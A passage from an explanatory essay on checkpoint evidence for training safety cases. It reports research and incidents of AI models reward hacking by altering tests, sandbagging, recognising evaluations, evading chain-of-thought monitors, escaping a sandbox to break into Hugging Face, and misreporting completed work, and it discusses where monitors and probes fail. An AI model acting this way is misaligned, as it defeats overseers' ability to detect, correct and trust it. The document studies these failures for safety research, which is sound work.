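Wang and colleagues found evidence that the toxic persona feature can give early warning of misalignment. They trained models on different mixtures of good and bad data. The feature strengthened when as little as 5% of the data was bad, although the models still showed no misalignment in tests. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

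These are finished models trained on different data, not successive checkpoints of one run. The result shows that the feature responds to smaller amounts of bad data than the tests do, but not whether the feature strengthens before the model starts failing the tests when it trains on bad data throughout. A developer who treated the feature as an alarm at 5% would also have stopped a run that was going to pass the tests. That would be a false alarm only if the finished model is safe in situations the tests don't cover.

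As in a test of Wheaton's order argument, one measure may seem to change before another only because it is more sensitive. Suppose the probability of a misaligned answer is σ(g), with σ as in the probe formula and g measuring how strongly the model favours that answer over a safe one. If g rises steadily through −6, −4, −2 and 0, the probability goes from 0.25% to 1.8%, 12% and 50%. When g is −6, a test with 100 answers has a 78% chance of finding no misalignment, even if g has already risen a long way. An internal measure could detect the rise at once.

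Wang and colleagues did follow behaviour through training in one set of experiments. They used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for incorrect responses. Misalignment grew as training went on, and the models rewarded for bad advice mentioned alternative personas in their written reasoning more often than the original model did. These models learned from a numerical reward, so they weren't copying a bad character from text written by another model, which makes it more plausible that the character was already available. But later checkpoints also became less coherent, and the team reported results from the last checkpoint that stayed within the limits they had set on incoherence.

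### Sudden or gradual

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues looked for a transition during fine-tuning. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small adapter beside them. The adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer's output. A rank-1 adapter has only one, which makes the change easy to follow. According to the summary of their result in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the adapter learned its direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps across several model families and sizes.

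A rank-1 adapter can produce emergent misalignment, which is evidence against the model learning separate habits, because one direction leaves little room to store many unrelated changes. Larger fine-tuning runs have more room and may work differently.

Turner and colleagues detected the transition by measuring how sharply the adapter's vector v turns. At step t, the measure is

turn = cosine similarity of (v at t − 5) − (v at t) and (v at t + 5) − (v at t)

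The measure equals −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and +1 if it reverses. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) applied this measure to a model trained alternately on risky and safe data. It found a spike at step 200, but no relationship between the spike and the model's misalignment scores. A sharp turn therefore isn't a reliable sign of misalignment by itself. This doesn't refute the original result, because alternating the data is a different experiment from training on bad data throughout.

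Arnold and Lörch (2025) measured behaviour with order parameters, which in physics are numbers that distinguish one state of a system from another, as magnetisation does for a magnet. For a language model, an order parameter could be the share of answers that a judge rates as misaligned. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, they found that behaviour changed substantially later than the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss slopes at the model's current parameters. This is better evidence of timing than the data mixtures because it comes from within training. But a steep slope shows only that the model could learn something quickly. It doesn't identify a persona, and it is consistent with all three accounts.

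Zhang and colleagues describe a more gradual relationship. In most of their comparisons, misalignment increased smoothly as the loss on the bad data fell. They also varied the learning-rate schedule on one dataset to look for runs that fitted the bad data just as well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. On their largest sets of questions, the largest such gain in alignment was about 4 points out of 100. Broad misalignment was therefore hard to separate from learning the data with this method.

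These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measure different things. A direction can settle quickly while its effect on behaviour is still growing. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) found that the main direction of change was nearly the same for adapters of rank 4 and rank 16, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, although misalignment increased with rank. Whether misalignment appears to rise smoothly or suddenly also depends on the horizontal axis. If the loss falls suddenly, misalignment could jump when plotted against training steps but rise smoothly when plotted against loss.

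All-or-nothing scoring may exaggerate jumps here too, since Vetter and colleagues count an answer as misaligned only if a judge gives it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and more than 50 for coherence. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied sudden jumps in other fine-tuning tasks and concluded that they came from smooth changes in the scores a model gives to competing words, much like the steady rise of g. The evidence for a phase transition in the strict sense is therefore weak, even if the adapter's direction forms quickly.

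### Steering while the model trains

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, for traits that researchers choose in advance, such as malice or sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the calculation:

persona vector = average activations when the model shows the trait − average activations when it doesn't

According to Barez and colleagues, Chen's team found that the distance a model moved along the vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with the change in the trait. This movement could have been a by-product rather than a cause of the change, so the team also added the vector to the activations during fine-tuning, which limited how much of the trait the model acquired.

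The persona account explains why pushing a model towards malice during training makes it less malicious afterwards. Suppose fitting the bad data requires a total shift of 1 along the persona direction. If researchers supply 0.6 of that shift during training, the model has to learn only 0.4, which is all that remains when they stop steering. If they instead push the model away by 0.6, it has to learn 1.6 to compensate. Removing the direction from the activations leaves no shift along it.

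*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that fits the second and third cases. Steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction during training raised broad misalignment from about 24% to 51%, whereas steering it by the same amount in a random direction lowered misalignment. Removing the persona direction also reduced misalignment. This is some of the best evidence for the mechanism, because if the direction were only an indicator of misalignment, there would be no reason to expect steering away from it to make misalignment worse. However, the team trained only one seed for each version.

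In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), fine-tuning on data that displayed a trait raised its frequency from 4–34% to 89–100%, and adding the trait's vector during training only partly prevented the increase. Each result again came from a single run. The model may have acquired the rest of the trait through other directions, or the steering may have been too weak. The same study suggests that persona vectors partly overlap with the mechanisms for refusing requests, so successful steering along one can't fully rule out the lost-training account.

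### Forecasts from before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning strengthens something the model already has, as the persona account claims, researchers may be able to predict the outcome before training starts. Chen's team compared training data with persona vectors and could flag datasets, and even single examples, that would induce a trait.

Two studies from 2026 predict which questions will get misaligned answers. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activations on each test question before fine-tuning and measured them along 150 random directions. They then trained a simple statistical model on these measurements to predict the alignment scores after fine-tuning, and it accounted for 20–50% of the variation in scores between questions. Since the directions were random, the result doesn't involve personas.

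In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between each question's activations and the average activations on the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to the training data got more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. The team averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single questions, but it appeared across many layers.

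Li and colleagues argue that this rules out a general evil persona. When they prompted ordinary models to act evil, distance had almost no average effect on how harmful the answers were. But the models differed widely. In Olmo, one of the four, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning. A persona could also be stronger in contexts that resemble the training data, so the results count against a complete change of character but not against a persona that depends on context.

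A second result is harder to reconcile with one shared persona. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo on bad medical advice, then removed the direction most associated with the model's misalignment. This cut the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the corresponding direction from an Olmo model trained on insecure code raised that model's rate to 15.3%. At least in this model, the two datasets didn't strengthen the same thing.

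Context also matters for repair. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on bad code and fine-tuned it on correct health advice. Within 35 steps, its misalignment score fell to 0.5%. Such quick recovery from training on an unrelated subject suggests one shared cause. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which later training on harmless data only hid the misalignment, which returned on prompts that resembled the original bad data.

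### A test that would separate the accounts

The experiments so far make it likely that persona features contribute to emergent misalignment, but the order of events and how much of the effect these features explain remain uncertain. A forked run could address both questions. Researchers would fine-tune copies of one model on insecure code, on secure code, and on insecure code with the persona direction removed at every step. They would train a fourth group on insecure code while holding the refusal and assistant features at their original strength.

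They would choose the features from an earlier run, save a checkpoint every few steps, and train several seeds of each version. They could track the probability the model gives to a fixed set of misaligned answers, rather than count how often such answers appear, to make the behavioural measure as sensitive as the internal one. Some of these answers would be close to the training topic and others far from it.

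If the persona account is right, near and distant misaligned answers should become more likely together, and removing the persona direction should prevent most of this increase without stopping the model from learning to write insecure code. If misalignment spreads just as far without that direction, the persona features are a by-product of the change. Developers might still use them as a warning sign, but a safety case couldn't rely on suppressing them.

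## Checkpoint evidence from developers' reinforcement learning runs

In most experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers supplied the bad examples, but in reinforcement learning a model can produce its own. If a coding model gets full marks by altering the tests instead of fixing the program, training makes it more likely to do so again. Altering the tests is an example of reward hacking, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines as finding ways to receive high rewards without achieving the intended outcome.

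*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, hypothesizes that reward hacking is inevitable because developers have to compress complicated human intentions into a single score or a right-or-wrong check. Strong pressure to raise the score then leads a model to exploit whatever the compression left out. If this hypothesis is even roughly right, a high reward is weak evidence of what a model has learned. A training rationale for a reinforcement learning run therefore has to include an explanation of why the model learned the intended task instead of learning to exploit weaknesses in its scoring.

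One such rationale is that developers can train the tricks away. OpenAI says that, for runs on its most capable models, it is improving the reward models that detect unsafe behaviour, training models to be honest about their actions, and reducing behaviour that exploits graders. A model should stop using a trick that no longer earns reward. But it might instead learn to use only the tricks that graders miss, and its reward would rise in much the same way in both cases.

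Researchers could distinguish these explanations by running every checkpoint on a fixed set of tasks with two kinds of loophole, one that the training grader can detect and one that only the researchers know about. Later checkpoints should exploit both kinds less if training removes the tendency to cheat, but only the detectable kind less if training teaches the model to avoid getting caught.

### Predicting reward hacking between checkpoints

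Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Abahana and colleagues that compares successive checkpoints in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a model of people's preferences supplies the reward. The study sorts the changes between checkpoints into four categories. In reward hacking, the model being trained earns high rewards while its quality for human users falls. In collapse, both reward and quality fall. The other two are proxy under-alignment and disagreement specific to one evaluator.

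Sorting the changes this way revealed failures that don't show up in checkpoint averages. For example, if quality rose by 2 points on 90% of prompts and fell by 10 points on the rest, the average would still rise by 0.8 points.

Abahana's team also fitted a model that predicts future reward hacking from measurements taken during training, including how uncertain the reward model is, how far the policy has drifted and how varied its outputs are. The predictions had a ROC-AUC of 0.82, which means that a randomly chosen case that led to reward hacking has an 82% chance of getting a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case that didn't. Guessing would give 50%.

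A predictor with this ROC-AUC is useful, but it would produce many false alarms if reward hacking were uncommon. If 10 of 100 changes between checkpoints led to reward hacking, the predictor might catch 74% of those and wrongly flag 26% of the others. About 7 of its 31 alarms would then be correct. A developer could reasonably respond to an alarm by running extra tests on the next checkpoint, but would need more evidence before stopping an expensive run.

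The result also doesn't show what causes the hacking. If the reward model's uncertainty accounts for most of the predictive power, that would support the compression account, because hacking would then appear where the score is least reliable. A more direct test would fork a run and keep some copies closer to the starting policy. If drift causes the hacking, those copies should hack less.

Developers can also try to forecast a large run from smaller ones. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and used smaller-scale training to assess the model's behaviour and gather evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. How well alignment results carry over to larger runs is uncertain. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Snell and colleagues that fine-tunes small models to predict whether a capability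 will emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. That is a modest increase in scale, and it is easier to score whether a model can do a task than whether it tends to cheat.

### Snapshots in Anthropic's system cards

Developers often release a model with a system card that describes how they tested it. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes results from partly trained copies of the model, which the company calls snapshots. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the relevant passage in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

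Anthropic checked whether Opus 4.6 was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in tests for dangerous capabilities, which would make it look less dangerous than it is. The company drew 1,000 test transcripts at random from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a "helpful-only" snapshot, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript, and a researcher reviewed its verdict wherever it gave a sandbagging score above zero or a high score for concerning behaviour. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

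If each snapshot supplied a quarter of the sample, about 500 transcripts came from the partly trained ones. Finding no cases in 500 rules out a rate above about 0.6% at 95% confidence, provided the grader would have noticed every case. If it would have noticed only half, the limit is about 1.2%. A grader is also likely to miss deliberate wrong answers when the model gives no sign that they are deliberate.

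Anthropic's other check depends less on the model revealing that it is deliberately underperforming. Researchers manually reviewed cases where scores fell sharply between earlier and later checkpoints. An earlier checkpoint's score shows what the model could do then, so a later drop needs an explanation. But this check can miss a model that hides only its new gains in ability. If its true ability rises from 40% to 70% and it deliberately scores 50%, its measured score still rises, so there is no drop to investigate.

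A sample of this size also can't show much about behaviour that occurs once in a million uses. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Jones and colleagues for such cases. It estimates how likely the model is to give a harmful response to each query in a small sample, and uses the highest of these probabilities to predict the risk for up to 1,000 times as many queries. Applying the method to successive checkpoints could show a risk growing before any sample contained a harmful response.

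In one customer-service test, Claude Opus 4.5 should have refused requests for a modification, but it looked for loopholes in the policy that would let it help. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* quotes a passage in which Anthropic says the behaviour emerged without explicit instruction and "persisted across multiple evaluation checkpoints". The behaviour was therefore not limited to one checkpoint, although this doesn't show when in training it began.

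Anthropic also tested why the model used the loopholes. When researchers revised the policy to state explicitly that it was meant to prevent every route to a modification, the model stopped using them. A model that cared only about pleasing the customer would probably have kept looking for loopholes, so the result suggests that this model was following the policy's wording. Whether its use of loopholes counts as misalignment is debatable. The benchmark scored it as a failure, while Anthropic described it as creative problem solving.

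Anthropic has also judged overall alignment risk by comparing one released model with another. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that Anthropic had assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. In an argument of this kind, any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the later one. In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. These incidents are relevant to whether the models are safe, but they don't show whether training worked as a training story describes.

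### Later checkpoints may recognise the test

Behavioural tests become harder to interpret if a model learns to recognise them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it believes the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. At an early checkpoint it recognises 5% of the tests, so researchers measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.5%. At a late checkpoint it recognises 60%, and the measured rate drops to 4%. This drop makes the model look better aligned, although its behaviour outside tests hasn't changed.

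The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. If researchers knew which tests a model had recognised, they could calculate its misbehaviour rate on the rest. The unrecognised tests may be harder or less typical, so that rate may not apply to ordinary use. Researchers could also find a direction in the activations that tracks recognition and steer against it at each checkpoint. If steering increases misbehaviour more at later checkpoints than at earlier ones, recognition probably caused some of the apparent improvement.

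The easiest way to detect recognition is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This works only if the model writes down what matters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, does this less reliably than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without detection and sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in its reasoning.

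This decline makes an encouraging result in the same overview harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor catches it. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean a third less misbehaviour. Astra was also better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope in OpenAI's other evaluations, so some of the improvement is probably real.

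OpenAI says it improved Astra's alignment through changes ranging from the composition of its pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. This is the start of a training rationale. But Astra and Sol differ in many ways, so comparing the finished models can't show which change helped. A forked run could isolate the effect of a single change.

A test can also miss a failure because nobody thought to include the situation that produces it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model the company had trained for long tasks. Employees saw kinds of failure that the existing evaluations hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations. Developers who keep earlier checkpoints can run a new evaluation on all of them to find out when the failure began.

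### Safety cases for training runs

A training run needs its own safety argument because a model can do damage before anyone releases it. Anthropic wrote in its sketches of safety cases that the argument should ideally put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system.

OpenAI published guidelines for such arguments on 29 September 2026. They cover only reinforcement learning. Under the guidelines, a company should prepare a structured safety case before a frontier run, and several senior managers should each be able to veto it, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. These managers would also be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.

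Other guidelines cover the training itself. Developers should check the training tasks for loopholes and adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit them. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, since rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable could teach a model to hide the rest. The guidelines also include an analysis of earlier runs, worst-case stress tests, and a way to return to an earlier checkpoint, according to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

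OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also treat an attempt at misaligned behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. Recording attempts would also help checkpoint tests show how a tendency changes, because the number of successes depends partly on the safeguards.

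The guidelines in his outline would give developers more evidence about behaviour and more opportunities to stop a run. They do not require developers to predict which mechanism the run will produce, or what researchers should see at intermediate checkpoints if that mechanism is forming. The analysis of earlier runs comes closest, because a team could use it to make such predictions for the next run.

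OpenAI also gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training for the first time, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A training rationale for Astra therefore depends partly on what those models reward. If one of them later turns out to be misaligned, developers need to know which runs it influenced. The September guidelines recommend that companies be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers.

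Barez and colleagues propose a more explicit procedure, in which developers monitor a chosen quantity at each checkpoint and intervene in training if it leaves a preset range. They then test whether the problem is gone and whether it returns as training continues. Barez and colleagues found no published system that carries out the whole procedure at scale. OpenAI has described several of the steps, some as working practices and others as recommendations.

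| Measure | Status in OpenAI's public statements |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of all frontier reinforcement learning runs | In use, with response times for one incident during training |
| Alignment evaluation that can block internal use | In use for Astra |
| Safety review before a model moves to the next stage | In use by November 2026 |
| Measurement during training of how easy a model is to monitor | In use by November 2026 |
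| Safety case before a frontier reinforcement learning run | September guideline, listed among new processes in November |
| Blocking thresholds for recognising tests | September guideline |

In November, OpenAI added that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, when a model's alignment is less certain, and that it depends more heavily on monitoring and sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a model can reach). This is sensible, but it means OpenAI can consider a run safe to carry out without having confirmed any account of what the model is learning.

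OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the company's tests can affect its decisions. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become worse at being honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra had therefore lost some of the improvement shown by its predecessor's better alignment scores.

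OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning. If a new run from that base avoids both problems, the earlier reinforcement learning will be their most likely cause.

### Monitoring while a run is under way

The most specific figures OpenAI has published about misbehaviour during training concern detection speed. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports two tests of OpenAI's expanded monitoring system. In one, OpenAI replayed recorded activity from a July incident in which its agents escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in.

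That was a retrospective test on an incident OpenAI already knew about when it expanded the system. A second incident, in September, provides better evidence. A model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. One detection doesn't show how many other incidents the system missed.

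The system's first layer uses deliberately sensitive activation probes. OpenAI also gives further review to a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear, which lets it estimate what they miss. If reviewers found 3 real problems in that sample, for example, the probes would have missed about 60 in total.

However, frontier reinforcement learning runs skip this layer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, and their activity goes straight to a second model that reviews the agent's conversations, reasoning and tool use. This check is more thorough than a simple probe, but it depends more on what the model writes down, and Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. Recording probe scores from these runs would help test a training story, even if the scores aren't suitable for raising alarms, because researchers could check whether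 an internal signal changed before the behaviour did.

An alert shows when a model misbehaved, but the model may have acquired the tendency long before. To find out when, developers could run each saved checkpoint in a safe copy of the situation and measure how often it misbehaves. They could then restart training several times from a checkpoint saved shortly before the rate began to rise, leaving the suspected tasks out of some of the runs. OpenAI's guidelines recommend finding the root cause of misalignment incidents, and this would be a way to do so. The method requires closely spaced checkpoints, as well as the rewards and transcripts from that part of the original run.

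### Who can check

Outsiders can test many claims about pretraining on Pythia's public checkpoints, but these models had no reinforcement learning, so they can't show how reward hacking develops. Access to a finished model doesn't solve this problem either. Barez and colleagues point out that OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose parameters are public, are much harder to fine-tune than comparable models. Outsiders can confirm this resistance, but they can't check an explanation of how it formed because OpenAI hasn't fully disclosed the training that produced it.

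Developers also have a good reason not to publish checkpoints from their most capable runs. OpenAI encrypts checkpoints as part of its protections for Astra and similar models, because Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws. A checkpoint from late in training may have most of the final model's abilities but less of its safety training, so a stolen copy could be more dangerous than the finished model under controlled access.

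Evaluators could avoid this risk by testing the checkpoints on the developer's own systems. They would need to choose the checkpoints and test inputs themselves, because the developer could otherwise leave out the part of the run where its explanation failed. They would also need the developer's predictions before the run began, and enough detail about the rewards and data to work out what a rival explanation predicts. In August, OpenAI made a much looser commitment, saying that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed.

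InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. At the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor how the models work. The proposals leave open who would enforce this and what role governments would have.

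OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own models' progress on it. But outsiders can't verify the values, which come from the company's internal code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values from different labs are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A reinforcement learning run could therefore make a model considerably more capable without moving it much closer to a threshold.

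Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The body could help test training stories if its members agreed on which checkpoints to save, how long to keep them and which outsiders could run tests on them.

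## What checkpoint evidence can confirm and what it misses

Evaluators with full access to a developer's checkpoints would still have to decide how much a successful prediction shows. It supports a training rationale only to the extent that rival explanations predicted something else. For example, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a probe that detected reward hacking almost perfectly on new examples but added almost nothing to simple checks of the model's output. The model was cheating by copying a value from the prompt, which anyone could see in its answer. A rise in the probe's signal between checkpoints would confirm that the model was learning to cheat, but every explanation of why it was cheating would predict the same rise.

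A match also counts for less if the instrument measures something other than what its name suggests. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that one type of deception probe detects whether the model is working under deceptive instructions, not whether it deceives anyone. If a training story predicts that honesty training will make a model less deceptive, and the probe's signal falls over successive checkpoints, the model may deceive people less, or training may only have changed how it represents such instructions. Probes trained only on neutral examples also failed after trivial changes to the text, although adding examples in just four other styles helped them work on new styles. A model's own style changes during training, so the signal from a style-sensitive probe could fall even if the model is no less deceptive.

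A match between predictions and checkpoints also can't make up for a badly chosen training goal. If a developer wanted a model that follows the wording of its instructions, as Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to do in the customer-service test, every checkpoint prediction could come true and the model would still look for loopholes.

### Explaining the past and forecasting

A retrospective test examines old checkpoints after the outcome is known, while a prospective test fixes its prediction beforehand. Barez and colleagues describe the early-warning evidence as almost entirely retrospective. That includes most of the evidence for the LLC, since researchers matched changes in the LLC to known events after training had ended. Nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition before it happens.

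Looking back makes it easy to find an apparent precursor. Suppose researchers have 50 unrelated measurements of a run, and each has a 5% chance of changing shortly before a capability appears. They then have a 92% chance of finding at least one that seems to have given early warning. A prospective test avoids this problem. Researchers would:

1. Develop the measure and its threshold on earlier runs, then leave both unchanged.
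2. Record what the measure should do in a new run, what should follow and how soon.
3. Take the readings on schedule, before they see any scores for the capability itself.
4. Include runs in which the capability may never appear, so that they can count false alarms.
5. Compare the forecast with one that doesn't use the model's internals.

The comparison in the last step can be a hard test for an internal measure. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear soon after about 2 billion tokens at most model sizes, so anyone who knows this can predict the jump in the in-context learning score by counting tokens. An internal measure is useful here only if it predicts the jump better than the token count does.

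Researchers have set out the forecasting problem most clearly for memorisation. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 project in which Biderman and colleagues tried to predict, before a model was fully trained, whether it would memorise a particular passage. Biderman's team based its forecasts on smaller models and on early checkpoints of the same run. The team prioritised catching as many memorised passages as possible, because a miss means training a full model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm wastes only a trial run that uses little compute.

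A false alarm during a frontier run costs far more, so developers would need a different threshold. Memorisation is also easy to score, since the model either reproduces the passage or doesn't. Forecasts of a model's goals would need an equally clear way to check afterwards whether they were right.

### Small models and single runs

Researchers usually test training claims on small models first. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) offer some support for this practice in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They tested Pythia models on four simple tasks, including one in which the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Models of different sizes generally learned each task after a similar amount of text. They also worked out the algorithm that a model with 160 million parameters used for the names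 task, and found most of the same steps in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

But some details didn't carry over. The larger models used a type of attention head that was missing from the 160-million-parameter model's circuit. Another type of head lowers the probability of words that have already appeared. These heads hurt performance in the model where researchers first studied the task but improved it in Pythia, so a check that treated them as a sign of trouble would have been wrong for Pythia.

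A mechanism's importance can also change with model size. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that a set of examples illustrates. They gave 12 models ten examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, followed by a new case. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two types of head had similar effects on accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads, as long as they kept the strongest function-vector heads. Someone who studied only the smallest model would expect induction heads to matter much more in the larger models than they do.

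Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do at all, may allow a wider variety of algorithms. Many alignment claims have this problem because they are about situational awareness or planning, which a small model may lack. When the mechanism exists at every size tested, researchers can look for a trend and predict the result at the next size, which is safer than assuming that the smallest and largest models work alike.

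A single run is also weak evidence that a training method is reliable. If the method produces the predicted mechanism in its only run, its true success rate could still be as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. This matters less for claims about only the model from that run, because researchers can look for the mechanism in that model directly, as far as their tools allow. Developers need more runs to show that their method reliably produces the mechanism.

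### Events between checkpoints

A behaviour can begin and end between two checkpoints. Suppose developers save a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and a coding model cheats on one kind of task for 300 steps until they fix the grader. The chance that a checkpoint captures the cheating is only 30%.

Missing the episode could matter if its effects last. The model might keep a related habit, or developers might already have used its answers to train another model. A later checkpoint could reveal the habit without showing where it came from. Developers can preserve some of the missing evidence by keeping rewards and transcripts from every step, since the cheating would appear in the transcripts. But they still couldn't examine the model's activations from that period unless they could reproduce that part of the run exactly.

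### Concepts nobody looked for

Researchers usually choose probes based on what the training data might teach. Barez and colleagues describe subliminal learning, which defeats this approach. Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can acquire a teacher model's hidden bias by training on seemingly unrelated data from the teacher, such as number sequences. Someone who read those numbers would have no reason to test the student's checkpoints for the bias.

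Schrodi and colleagues later traced the transfer to a small set of tokens, so filtering the data by its overall meaning might not remove the cause. Developers who train one model on another's output could compare the student's features with the teacher's, but they would still have to notice the relevant feature among tens of thousands.

### Conditions nobody tested

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes two reasons why a model that behaves well in evaluations may misbehave after deployment. The first is distribution shift, where the real environment differs from the test environment. For instance, users may collectively put far more effort than the evaluators did into finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The second is that inputs that cause catastrophic misbehaviour may be too rare to appear in a test but common enough to occur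 when many people use the model.

Testing many checkpoints can give a false sense of coverage if developers reuse the same inputs. Suppose one input in 100,000 triggers a dangerous response, and developers run the same 10,000 inputs on each of 50 checkpoints. They collect 500,000 responses, but the chance that their inputs include a trigger is only about 10%. If they used new inputs for every checkpoint and the triggers worked throughout training, the chance of finding one would be over 99%.

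New inputs make comparisons between checkpoints less reliable, because a change in results might come from the inputs instead of the model. Developers can track changes with a fixed set of inputs and use the rest of their testing budget for new ones.

### Training after the last check

Checks on a base model may no longer apply once developers fine-tune it, because training on a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of those examples, as in emergent misalignment. Clymer and colleagues note that a deployed system might also learn from new data and become more dangerous. They recommend that auditors keep testing whether a safety case holds and revoke the system's certification if new evidence invalidates the case.

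Stopping the checks too soon can also make a temporary result look permanent. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models on sequences of handwritten characters and labels. The model had to supply the label for the last character in each sequence. It could copy the label from a matching character earlier in the sequence, or it could memorise the labels, because each type of character kept the same label throughout training.

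The team tested which strategy the model was using by giving it sequences with randomly reassigned labels, where only copying works. Chan and colleagues had earlier stopped comparable runs after 500,000 steps and seen no sign that copying would fade. When the new team trained for up to 100 times as long, copying became strong and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling.

Making the model deeper didn't stop it from losing the ability to use examples, although a penalty on large parameters seemed to. The result refutes the general assumption that a capability will persist as long as the loss keeps improving. But the task was artificial, so the result doesn't show that large language models will lose the ability to use examples.

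### The same capability, a different mechanism

The models in that experiment kept answering ordinary training sequences correctly after they had switched from copying to using memorised labels. Researchers who tested only those sequences would have missed the change. A model's continued capability therefore may not show that the original mechanism is still present.

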